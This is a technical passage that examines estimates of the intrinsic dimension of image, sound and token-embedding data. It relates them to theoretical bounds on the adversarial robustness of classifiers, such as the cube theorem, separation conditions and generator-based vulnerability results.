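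Stanczuk and colleagues supported their higher MNIST estimates with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at the MLE's estimate and levelled off near their own. However, an autoencoder can need more than k numbers to encode k-dimensional data. A circle is one-dimensional, but one number cannot encode it continuously without giving two points the same code.

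### What a test of the manifold hypothesis would require

All these methods return a number even if the data do not lie near a manifold. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, developed an algorithm for deciding whether a suitable manifold exists. The user must specify five things in advance:

- the largest dimension allowed;
- the largest volume allowed;
- the smallest reach allowed, where the reach is the greatest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold;
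- how far the data may lie from the manifold on average;
- the required probability of a correct answer.

The limits on volume and reach rule out long, winding curves that thread through all the data points. Tight bends and separate parts that almost touch both make the reach small. Given all five values, the algorithm decides whether a manifold within roughly these limits fits the data or no such manifold does. The two cases overlap, so either answer is acceptable in borderline situations.

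A dimension estimate sets only k among these limits, and it does not measure how well a manifold fits the data. It can also hide a mixture of parts with different dimensions. Stanczuk and colleagues combined a 10-dimensional sphere with a 30-dimensional one, and their method gave 10 or 31 depending on the starting point. Averaging these estimates would have given a dimension that neither sphere has. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) argues for testing whether data lie near several manifolds instead of one, citing an observation by Lerman and collaborators that real data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds.

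A dimension estimate based on distances between neighbouring data points cannot settle whether the support is full-dimensional, because imperceptible noise can make it so while hardly changing the distances between typical photographs. A formal test of whether the data lie near a manifold cannot settle this either, because it allows them to lie slightly off the manifold. The test could still be informative about robustness if the permitted distance were small compared with the perturbation size ε. The number of samples needed to fit a manifold grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension k but does not depend on the dimension n of the surrounding space.

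## What the estimates show, and where the manifold description fails

Photographs have thousands of coordinates, but most estimates of their intrinsic dimension k are below 100. These estimates are good evidence that a small share of directions accounts for most of the variation, but much weaker evidence that photographs lie near a single smooth manifold. Several newer measurements count against that idea.

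### Estimates for five image datasets

Pope and colleagues applied the MLE to all five datasets in the table, using different numbers of neighbours m. On four of the datasets they also tried TwoNN, GeoMLE and a graph method. GeoMLE corrects the MLE for curvature and uneven density by tracking how the estimate changes with neighbourhood size. The graph method measures distances along chains of neighbouring images and compares them with distances on spheres of known dimension.

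| Dataset | Coordinates n | MLE, m = 3 | MLE, m = 5 | MLE, m = 20 | TwoNN | GeoMLE | Graph method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 25 | 7 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 7 | 21 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 | 18 | 23 | 9 | 93 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 26 | 11 | 96 | 7 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | – | – | – |

The highest MLE for ImageNet, 43, is about 0.03% of the number of coordinates. The MLE ranks the five datasets in the same order for every m. The other methods rank them differently. TwoNN, for example, gives the MNIST digits a higher dimension than the CIFAR-100 photographs. The estimates for CIFAR-10 range from 7 to 96. Pope and colleagues preferred the MLE because the other three methods were far off for dog pictures generated from ten inputs. GeoMLE greatly overestimated the dimension of those pictures, but it did well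 on high-dimensional cubes, so its estimate of 96 for CIFAR-10 is hard to dismiss entirely.

In their experiment with added noise, the noisiest copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs varied in thousands of directions and had an MLE of 197. If the original photographs had varied as strongly in that many directions, their MLE would have been much higher than 21. But adding noise in 256 directions raised the MLE only to 28, so an MLE of 21 is compatible with a k in the hundreds.

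Estimators can also be checked on images with a known number of changing factors. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux used 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only the lighting and two coordinates of the camera position vary, so k should be 3. TwoNN gave 3.5 and the MLE 4.3, but local PCA gave 10.1 and its curvature-corrected version, CA-PCA, gave 25.7. CA-PCA's overestimate here makes its estimate of 85 for the handwritten digit 1 less credible, but it does not explain the diffusion-based estimate of 66 for the same digit.

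### Variance along straight directions

Principal components give a simpler count. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated that 86 components account for 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10, the numbers are 98 and 216.

These counts exceed the neighbour-based estimates, as one would expect from curved data. Sliding a pen stroke sideways, for example, is a single variation, but it changes different pixels at each step. This may be why capturing 95% of the variance takes 20% of the coordinates in MNIST but only 7% in CIFAR-10.

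Whether the remaining 5% matters depends on ε. If each CIFAR-10 coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total variance is 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192, and 5% of that is 9.6. A typical photograph then lies about √9.6 ≈ 3.1 from the flat 216-dimensional set that PCA finds. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 moves a photograph by only 0.55, so the photographs are not close to the flat set on the scale that matters for robustness. They could still be close to a curved manifold.

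### Indirect arguments for low dimension

If we choose every pixel at random, the result practically never looks like a photograph. Pope and colleagues cite this as support for the manifold hypothesis, following a textbook by Goodfellow and others. The argument shows that photographs fill a tiny part of the cube of possible images, but it gives little evidence about their dimension.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimated how small that part is by training a network to calculate the probability density of ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels. By their estimate, about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible images in this format are ImageNet-like. A set this small can still have full dimension. If each pixel could independently take any of 18 neighbouring brightness levels out of 256, there would be about as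 many possible images, and they would vary in all 4,096 directions.

Second, gradually changing the brightness or contrast of any photograph produces many similar photographs. This shows that photographs vary continuously in at least a few directions, which sets a lower limit on k but not an upper one.

Carlsson and others (2008), cited by Pope and colleagues, examined high-contrast patches of 3 × 3 pixels from photographs and found that the most common ones lie near a two-dimensional surface. This is direct evidence of curved, low-dimensional structure in natural images, but it covers only selected patches, and k could still be large for a whole image. A grey image of 30 × 30 pixels divides into 100 such patches. If each patch needed four numbers (two for its position on the surface, one for brightness and one for contrast), the whole image would need 400 numbers instead of 900. Neighbouring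 patches are related, so the true number is probably lower, but a study of single patches cannot show by how much.

A third argument comes from image generators. Because BigGAN has only 128 inputs, its pictures of each kind of object form a set of dimension at most 128, although each picture has 49,152 coordinates. This proves that a low-dimensional set can contain many convincing pictures, but the generator may leave out much of the variety of real photographs, so they need not lie on such a set. Diffusion models also weaken the argument, because they usually start from as many random numbers as the picture has coordinates.

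Neural networks learn to classify photographs from surprisingly few examples. In theory, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with k, so Pope and colleagues infer that k must be small. They tested whether k affects the number needed by training networks to distinguish two breeds of dog in generated pictures. Pictures made from more random numbers required more training examples, whereas enlarging the pictures had little effect. These experiments show that k matters for learning and the pixel count hardly does, but they don't establish that a small k is the main reason why learning from photographs works. Guth and colleagues found local dimensions too high to explain why it works, and suggest that photographs have some further regularity that nobody has yet described.

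### Different dimensions for different classes

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) considered this unrealistic for image data, since a handwritten 8 can presumably vary in more ways than a 1. They proposed that image data lie on several separate manifolds with different dimensions. This conflicts with the manifold hypothesis because the dimensions differ, since disconnected pieces of equal dimension would still count as one manifold.

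Brown and colleagues tested whether the pieces are separate by using a limitation of many generators. A generator that continuously transforms random numbers from a connected set cannot produce a support with gaps, so if the classes are separate, it has to place some pictures between them. Training one generator per class avoids this problem. The researchers compared the two approaches using the same computing budget, and added a control in which they divided the images into random groups. The table shows the FID score, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower.

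| Dataset | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Three of the five datasets clearly fit the prediction. On SVHN the random groups had the best average score, but the scores varied too much between runs to tell the methods apart. On CIFAR-100 the class generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class. When they grouped the images by similarity instead of by class, the score improved to 134.3.

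A better score does not prove a complete gap between classes. A practical generator's output can change only so quickly as its input changes, so it has nearly as much difficulty with a region containing very few images as with an empty one. Guth and colleagues' density estimate suggests that ImageNet images are connected. Lowering an image's contrast raises its estimated density, so one can fade any image to plain grey and then fade in another without passing through improbable images. The classes may therefore meet at images too faint to show anything. Neither result determines how far apart clearly recognizable images of different classes are.

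Brown and colleagues then applied the MLE to each class separately. The estimates differed widely between classes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on SVHN, perhaps because the wall, the lighting and the neighbouring digits in photographs of house numbers vary in much the same way whatever the central digit is. The differences on the other datasets persisted when they changed m, and repeated estimates on subsets of the images indicated that the differences were not due to chance. Classes with higher estimates were also harder to classify.

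Uneven sampling could account for some of these differences. Still, a single dimension for a whole dataset is at best an average over classes.

### Sensor noise, rounding and low light

The number of photons a camera pixel records varies randomly from one exposure to the next. If the average is 10,000, the count typically varies by about 100, or 1%. For a pixel value of 0.5, that is a random error of 0.005. Errors of this size in 3,072 coordinates would move an image by about 0.28 in ℓ2, half as far as changing every coordinate by 0.01. Shrinking a large photograph usually averages out much of this noise.

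Storing an image adds a further error, because each brightness value is rounded to one of 256 levels. The root-mean-square change per value is about 0.0011. Over all coordinates, this moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.06 and an ImageNet image by about 0.44. If k is small, almost all of this movement is off-manifold, because only k of the n directions run along the manifold. Digital photographs therefore do not lie exactly on a smooth low-dimensional manifold.

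In *3L-D* (2026), Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues at the optics company 3L-Optronics measured how noise affects dimension estimates. They built scale models of a city, a forest, a desert and countryside inside a light-proof box. A motorized stage repeated exactly the same movement under normal light and five levels of night-time light. Each scene therefore appears in six versions that match pixel by pixel, so any difference in dimension between them must come from the lighting and the noise.

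Under normal light, the MLE was about 2.2 and TwoNN about 3.1. In simulated night scenes, the estimates stayed the same under a full moon, then rose to about 7 under a cloudy full moon, 20 under a crescent moon, and 31 to 36 on an overcast night without a moon. The correlation between a frame and its normally lit version fell from 0.99 under the full moon to 0.23 in the darkest setting, where noise hid most of the scene.

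Rueff and colleagues take the low estimates under normal light as support for the manifold hypothesis. This evidence is weak because the scenes were models moving along a fixed path, and successive video frames are nearly identical. Such a recording would have a low dimension even if ordinary photographs did not.

The comparison between light levels is more informative. If the noise in each pixel is largely independent, the darkest frames vary in about as many directions as they have pixels, yet the estimates reached only 36. Rueff and colleagues acknowledge that both methods underestimate high dimensions, and they rely on the change between light levels rather than on the values themselves. The normally lit frames also contain noise, but it is too small relative to the distances between frames to affect the estimate. An estimate of 2 or 3 therefore describes the large differences between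 frames and doesn't rule out small random differences in every pixel.

### How dimension changes with scale

A ball of yarn looks like a point from far away and like a solid ball from nearby. Closer still, it is a one-dimensional thread, and under a microscope the thread has thickness. Its dimension is therefore 0, 3, 1 and 3 again, depending on the scale. Measuring the dimension of photographs also requires choosing a scale, and Guth and colleagues did so with added noise. They define the effective dimension around an image x in three steps:

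1. Add Gaussian noise with variance t to every pixel of x.
2. Let the best possible denoiser estimate x from the noisy copy.
3. Average the squared ℓ2 error over many noisy copies and divide it by t.

If x lies on a flat k-dimensional manifold, the denoiser can remove the noise that points away from the manifold but not the noise along it. The remaining squared error is about kt, so dividing it by t gives an estimate of k. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* builds on the related fact that the local dimension is a lower bound on the denoising loss used to train diffusion models.

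For Gaussian data, a direction with variance λ contributes λ/(λ + t) to the average effective dimension, where t is the variance of the noise. The contribution is close to 1 when the data vary much more than the noise, ½ when they vary equally, and close to 0 when the data vary much less. Suppose that data with 3,072 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 in 20 directions, 0.05 in 200 others and 0.001 in the rest. Their effective dimension is about 24 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 240 at 0.01 and about 3,040 at 0.0001, and all three values are correct for the same data.

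Guth and colleagues published their network's average denoising errors for 64 × 64 ImageNet images. Dividing those errors by the noise variance gives the following approximate averages.

| Noise level (standard deviation per coordinate) | Average effective dimension as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% |
| 0.006 | 60% |
| 0.03 | 27% |
| 0.18 | 8% |
| 1 | 1.3% |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has about the same ℓ2 length as a change of 0.01 to every coordinate. It falls between the second and third rows, so at that scale an average picture varies in between a quarter and three fifths of all directions. This is far more than the 0.03% that the MLE suggests for full-size ImageNet pictures.

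The effective dimension also varies greatly between images. For noise levels from about 0.00003 to 0.1, Guth and colleagues found that it spans almost the whole possible range within the dataset. An image of a small object on a blank background has a low effective dimension, because noise on the background is easy to recognize and remove. An image full of dense texture has a nearly full effective dimension, because fine noise resembles more texture.

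Several features of the method could raise these values. The network gives every image a positive density, so the effective dimension must approach n at extremely small scales. Rounding also affects the result at noise levels below about 0.003. An imperfect denoiser leaves more error than the best possible one, which raises the estimate. Reducing photographs to 64 × 64 pixels may also raise the share, because it removes many redundant pixels in smooth areas.

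The results do not seem to depend on the particular training images. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images, and the two networks' density estimates for any given image were almost the same. But this check cannot detect an error that both networks share.

The densities of individual test images differed by a factor of up to about 10^14,000. Textured images have much lower densities than plain ones, but they still appear in the dataset because they occupy a correspondingly larger volume. Guth and colleagues describe the spread in density as a lack of concentration of measure. The spread does not show that isoperimetry fails, because isoperimetry limits only smooth functions and the log density can change very quickly from one image to the next.

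### Sound and text

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also tested recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet. Each of the 6,240 recordings is represented by 616 numbers that describe its frequencies. TwoNN estimated the dimension at 9.1, the MLE at 14.3, local PCA at 34.4 and CA-PCA at 54.2. Earlier studies had suggested 16 to 22. As with images, all the estimates are far below the number of coordinates, but the largest is about six times the smallest.

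For text, the most direct test concerns token embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens (words or parts of words). In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these embeddings lie on a smooth manifold. They could not use the formal test by Fefferman and colleagues because it leaves the values of key constants unspecified.

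Their own test counts the tokens within distance r of a chosen token. On a k-dimensional manifold, a plot of the log of this count against log r is a straight line with slope k. If the slope changes significantly at a radius where the manifold should still look smooth, the test rejects the hypothesis that the tokens near the chosen one lie on a manifold. The table shows the results for four models, with the median slopes at small and larger radii.

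| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Tokens that fail the test | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 768 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 4,096 | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 4,096 | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 4,096 | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails, but a smooth manifold should have no such points. The estimated dimension also varies greatly between tokens. In Mistral7B, the small-radius dimension is 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

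Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser description in which the dimension may fall as the radius grows, as it would for a manifold with some thickness. Far fewer tokens failed this test: at most 19 for GPT2, three for Mistral7B, one for Llemma7B and none for Pythia6.9B. Most failures in the first test are therefore compatible with a thickened manifold.

The failures could also come from a manifold with sharp bends, because the test assumes a minimum smoothness, which the researchers chose by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. The results have limited relevance to adversarial examples in images. Token embeddings are numbers a model learned, not raw data, and someone who alters a text replaces whole tokens instead of shifting their coordinates by ε.

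### What remains of the manifold hypothesis

The estimated dimension of photographs differs between classes and between individual pictures, and at small scales it can be close to n. The estimates therefore do not support a single smooth manifold with a fixed dimension of 20 or 40, at least not at the scale of ordinary perturbations.

The data do support a weaker statement, that photographs vary strongly in relatively few directions and weakly in many others. In the CIFAR-10 calculation, the last 5% of the variance is spread over 2,856 directions, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 in a typical one. A perturbation of 0.55 along such a direction is about nine times the usual variation, so it moves the image to a place where photographs almost never occur. Yet the variation over all 2,856 directions together is 3.1, nearly six times the size of the perturbation. The data are therefore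 thin compared with ε in almost every direction taken individually, but as a whole they are not close to flat. More directions are thin around a picture with a plain background than around one with a dense texture.

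## What the impossibility bounds say about concentrated data

Because photographs vary only weakly in most directions, they occupy a tiny part of the cube of possible images. In the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, this appears as a very large density bound U. With the corrected exponent, the share of the class that is misclassified or vulnerable within ε in ℓ2 is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

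When this formula gives a negative number, the guarantee is empty. It stays empty until πε² is roughly as large as ln U.

### The cube bound for thin data

For a class that fills the cube evenly, a 99% guarantee requires an ε of only about 0.95. Suppose instead that 26 of the 3,072 coordinates vary evenly from 0 to 1, while each of the other 3,046 stays within 8/255 of mid-grey. The class fills (16/255)^3,046 of the cube, so U is about 10^3,663.

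For this class, the theorem gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 52. Two random points of the cube are typically 22.6 apart, and the cube's diagonal, from an all-black image to an all-white one, is 55.4. The published exponent would give a threshold of 37, still far more than the typical distance. Researchers who test classifiers on CIFAR-10 commonly allow an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, about a hundredth of the threshold of 52.

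Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrite the bound in terms of the mean squared change per pixel, γ = ε²/n, where n is the number of pixels. If U grows as e^(an) for some constant a, the bound guarantees nothing unless γ exceeds about a/π, no matter how many pixels the images have. In the example, a is about 2.7, so the bound guarantees something only if the attacker can change a typical pixel by more than 90% of the full brightness range.

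The bound also fails for data that vary in every direction if they vary only weakly in most of them. In CIFAR-10, 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance and the other 2,856 directions share the rest. A Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with given variances, so the variances set a lower limit on the peak density of the photographs. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25, at least one class must have a U of 10^1,647 or more, and the bound guarantees nothing for that class until ε reaches about 35. This estimate treats brightness as continuous, but it does not assume that the photographs lie near a manifold.

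### Does thickening the manifold help?

Shafahi and colleagues proposed blurring each pixel by up to ε₁, which makes U finite for data on a set with zero volume. The guarantee then applies to a second perturbation, ε₂, of the blurred image. Blurring a flat 26-dimensional set with ε₁ = 8/255 produces the thin class above. The table shows the result for other values of ε₁.

| Largest blur per pixel, ε₁ | Typical ℓ2 length of the blur | ε₂ at which the guarantee begins |
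|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.12 | 69, more than the cube's diagonal |
| 8/255 | 1.0 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 26 |
| 0.45 | 14 | 10 |

An attacker who starts from the clean image needs both the blur and the second perturbation, and their combination is not small in any row. The second perturbation becomes small only when ε₁ is close to 0.5, where the blur has replaced nearly all of the image with noise.

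Shafahi and colleagues note that attackers often take a random step away from the data before they search for an adversarial example. This step can help an attacker find weaknesses in a particular network, but it doesn't strengthen a guarantee about all classifiers.

### An empty bound does not prove robustness

The cube theorem compares every class with the whole cube, including parts that contain no data. This can hide vulnerability.

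Suppose two classes share a cube with sides of length ½, and each fills one half of it evenly. Each class occupies 2^−3,073 of the full cube, so U is 2^3,073 and the theorem, applied directly, gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26. But if we double every coordinate, the small cube becomes the full one and each class has a density bound of only 2. A 99% guarantee then requires an ε of about 1.04, which is 0.52 at the original scale. Every classifier is therefore wrong within 0.52 of almost every point in at least one of the two classes.

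The thin class with 26 wide directions can be just as exposed. Shrinking 3,046 of the full cube's coordinates produces it, and shrinking never moves two points farther apart. A set in the thin region therefore grows at least as fast under expansion as the corresponding set in the cube. If a classifier splits the thin region evenly between two labels, expanding either half by 0.5 covers at least 89.5% of the region, so at least 79% of the points are within 0.5 of a point with the other label. This holds even if the region is completely flat and its density bound is infinite.

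Thinness makes the perturbation larger relative to the distances between data points. Two random points in the thin region are typically about 2.5 apart, so a perturbation of 0.5 is 20% of that distance, compared with 2% in the full cube. However, this does not help when ε is fixed at 0.5. A classifier can escape the bound only if the other class lies outside the region, so that it does not have to divide the region.

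A large U makes such separation possible. A class with density bound U occupies at least 1/U of the cube, and expanding one class must not reach the other before ε equals the distance between them. The isoperimetric inequality therefore limits the class separation to

2 · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/U)/√(2π)

when both classes have the same U. For U = 1,000, this is about 2.5. For the classes to be 11 apart, about half the typical distance between random points of the cube, U must be at least about 10^43. The density bound has to be enormous for classes to lie that far apart, but an enormous density bound does not force them apart. Xiong and colleagues accordingly treat class separation as a property of its own, and note that there is no standard way of measuring it on real datasets.

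### Robustness requires small volume

Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier can have a robust error of at most δ for perturbations of size ε only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. The proof assumes that the data lie far enough inside a ball of radius 1 that no perturbation can move a point out of the ball.

1. The robust error is an average over the classes, so for at least one class it is no more than δ. Let A be the region to which the classifier assigns that class's label.
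2. A point of the class is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside A. The safe points therefore lie in a shrunken copy of A, which leaves out everything within ε of the boundary. This shrunken region S carries at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.
3. Expanding S by ε gives a region that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower limit on the volume of an expanded set. Here it implies that the n-th root of A's volume is at least the n-th root of S's volume plus ε times the n-th root of the unit ball's volume.
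4. Since A fits inside the unit ball, we can replace the ball's volume by A's in the last term. This gives

vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^n · vol(A) ≤ e^(−nε) · vol(A).

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the safe region has at most 4 × 10^−14 of A's volume. For n = 26, the limit is 77%, which is hardly a restriction. If the classes are equally common, the theorem applies to every class but guarantees a smaller share of each one's probability. For example, with ten classes and a robust error of 1%, every class must have at least 90% of its probability in such a small set.

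This condition is much weaker than the manifold hypothesis. A ball of radius 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions has 4 × 10^−14 of the unit ball's volume, so data spread evenly over the smaller ball satisfy the condition at ε = 0.01 even though they vary equally in all 3,072 directions. The existence of a robust classifier for photographs, such as human vision, is therefore evidence that photographs occupy a small volume, but not that their intrinsic dimension is low.

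### Separation makes a robust classifier possible

Concentration on a small volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since several classes may occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must place at least 1 − δ of its probability in some set, and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with robust error at most δ + γ then exists.

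The classifier assigns each class a region, which is the class's set expanded by ε, minus any overlap with the expanded sets of other classes. Points in a region get that class's label, and points outside every region can have any label. An input that starts in its class's set, and is more than 2ε from every other class's set, stays in its class's region after any perturbation smaller than ε. Pal and colleagues think a different construction might reduce the required distance from 2ε to ε.

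Volume does not appear in this condition. Separation does all the work, and small volume is a consequence of it in high dimensions.

Pal and colleagues use an example on a sphere to show how the density can make the sphere theorem uninformative. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, measured along the surface, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. In high dimensions, almost all of this cap's area lies near its outer edge. They choose a density for class 1 that exactly cancels this effect, so a random point of class 1 is equally likely to be at any distance from P between 0 and 0.1. This density is infinite at P, so the theorem guarantees nothing for class 1.

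A classifier that cuts the sphere at distance 0.1 from P is now partly robust. If the classes are equally common and ε is 0.01, the attack succeeds against one tenth of class 1 and almost none of class 2, so the robust error is about 5%. At ε = 0.1, however, all of class 1 is vulnerable, and the classifier is no better than one that always answers "class 2".

Pal and colleagues obtain stronger robustness when the two classes concentrate around opposite poles of the sphere. If each class covers its own half and its distance from its pole is uniformly distributed between 0 and π/2, splitting the sphere at the equator gives a robust error of only about 6% at ε = 0.1, in any dimension. If each class is instead uniform over its half, 99% of the points on a 3,071-dimensional sphere are vulnerable at ε = 0.056. In both cases the support is the whole sphere and the classes touch along the equator,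 so the difference comes only from how much probability lies near the boundary.

### From existence to a working classifier

The proof assumes that the right sets are already known and gives no general method for learning them. It is therefore compatible with the earlier constructions in which a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. Pal and colleagues expect clear pictures of dogs and cats to be well separated, because a small perturbation does not turn one into the other. But these sets may be so complex that a network learns them only approximately, well enough to classify ordinary pictures but not attacked ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also separates whether a robust classifier exists from whether known algorithms can find it, and describes high-dimensional geometry alone as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

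Shafahi and colleagues consider a classifier that may decline to answer. For thin data, such a classifier could label only points close to the data and refuse all others. An attacker could then easily cause a refusal but only rarely a wrong label.

Pal and colleagues constructed a working classifier for one special case, in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional flat subspace. The method approximates an input by a combination of stored training images, with a penalty on large coefficients. Solving an equivalent optimization problem picks out a small group of training images, and the classifier takes the most common label in the group. This group stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, so no perturbation inside the polyhedron can change the label. The polyhedron can extend far in some directions.

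On MNIST digits scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1, the subspace classifier had an ordinary accuracy of about 97%. Randomized smoothing, the comparison method, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It could certify fewer than 10% of the digits beyond an ε of about 0.06. When the attacker had to stay inside the polyhedra, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell below 10% at an ε of about 0.4, while the subspace classifier kept its original labels by construction.

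This comparison favours the subspace classifier, because a real attacker can leave the polyhedron. Calculating the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the polyhedron takes too long in practice. The theory also requires training images that lie exactly on the subspaces. For CIFAR-10, the method used another network's features instead of pixels. The guarantee therefore covers changes to the features, but a small change to the pixels might still alter the features a great deal.

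### Vulnerability on a low-dimensional manifold

Data can occupy no volume and still leave every classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves this for images that a generator produces from k independent Gaussian numbers, called latent variables. When k is smaller than the number of pixels, the images have no volume and the cube bound is vacuous.

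The proof applies Gaussian isoperimetry to the latent variables instead of the pixels. It assumes that the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L and that the classifier assigns each label to at most half of the images.

1. For any label, the latent points with other labels have probability at least ½.
2. By Gaussian isoperimetry, expanding this set by ε/L covers all but a small share of the latent points.
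3. Two latent points within ε/L of each other produce images within ε of each other. Nearly every image therefore has a differently labelled image within ε, and this second image also lies on the manifold.

The share of vulnerable images is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ε²/(2L²)).

At ε = 2L, this is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of the images. If they are scaled so that their typical length equals that of the latent vector, about √k, and the generator preserves distances, then L is 1 and the perturbation is 2/√k of an image's length. This ratio is 39% for k = 26, 20% for k = 100 and 3.6% for k = 3,072. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so low intrinsic dimension weakens the guarantee because k is small, whatever the codimension.

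The bound is stronger when there are more classes. Under another formula from Fawzi and colleagues, the average distance to a differently labelled image is at most 0.80L for two equally common classes, 0.47L for ten and 0.28L for a thousand.

The arrangement of the classes also matters. A flat cut through the latent space is the most robust way to divide it in two. With such a cut and L = 1, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can reach the other class from at most about 4% of the images. If the classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard in 100 latent dimensions, and the generator preserves distances, the same attacker can do so from at least 99% of them.

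Here too, a gap between the classes makes robustness possible. The theorem allows a generator to jump, so that two almost identical latent points can produce very different images. If the jumps can be as long as s, the perturbation grows from 2L to s + 2L. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, photographs cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of latent variables. Either the number is moderate, or the generator has jumps, as it would if each class had its own generator.

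The theorem also applies when the generator is imperfect. If s′ is the smallest average distance that generated images must be moved to match the distribution of real ones, the limit on the average distance increases by s′. The limit for real photographs can therefore be below 0.5 only if s′ is also below 0.5.

### On-manifold limits and off-manifold attacks

An attacker who may leave the manifold can do at least as well as one who must stay on it. Fawzi and colleagues showed that the advantage need not exceed a factor of two in perturbation size. Any classifier can be turned into a new one that replaces each input with the nearest image on the manifold before applying the original classifier. If an attacker moves an image by ε, the nearest image on the manifold is at most ε from the altered input, and so at most 2ε from the original image. The new classifier's label can therefore change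 only if the original classifier gives a different label to some image on the manifold within 2ε. High codimension cannot by itself make large off-manifold weaknesses unavoidable, though finding the nearest image may be difficult.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks using generators with 100 latent variables, fitted to SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table shows the size of the ℓ2 perturbation at which a quarter of the generated images become vulnerable, as a share of an image's typical ℓ2 norm.

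| Dataset and network | Limit for any classifier | On-manifold attack | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet after adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

Under unrestricted attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's robustness is about 1/500 of the limit, and adversarial training raises it to about 1/50. Projecting each input onto the manifold would in theory raise the ordinary network's robustness from 0.0002 to at least 0.003, half its on-manifold robustness. The true limit may be lower than 0.10, because the estimate depends on a cautious measure of the generator's smoothness. The limit does not include the factor L when the attacker perturbs the latent variables directly, and the ordinary network's robustness to that attack was about 1/5 of the limit.

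Javanmard and Mehrabi saw the same effect of latent dimension in the most accurate possible classifier for their generated digits, so errors in training can't explain it. The ℓ2 perturbation that first fooled this classifier had size 22.6 with one latent dimension, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. These figures come from individual images, so they illustrate the trend but don't measure it.

### Enlarged digits and photographs of the same size

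Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a b × b block, to separate the effect of the number of pixels from that of the data's structure. They proved that if every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for at least a share p of a class, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share. The converse also holds.

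In one direction, any classifier for enlarged digits can also classify small ones if they are enlarged first. Enlarging turns each changed pixel into b² changed pixels, which multiplies the ℓ2 length of a perturbation by b. Since the small digits have adversarial examples within ε, the classifier for enlarged digits must have them within bε. In the other direction, averaging each block shrinks an enlarged digit and divides the length of a perturbation by at least b.

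Enlarging also multiplies the length of every image by b, so the unavoidable perturbation stays the same relative to the image's length. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to U growing just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. Strictly speaking, because the copied pixels are identical, the enlarged digits have zero volume, so their U is infinite and the cube bound doesn't apply. The proof by enlarging and shrinking doesn't use U, so it avoids this problem.

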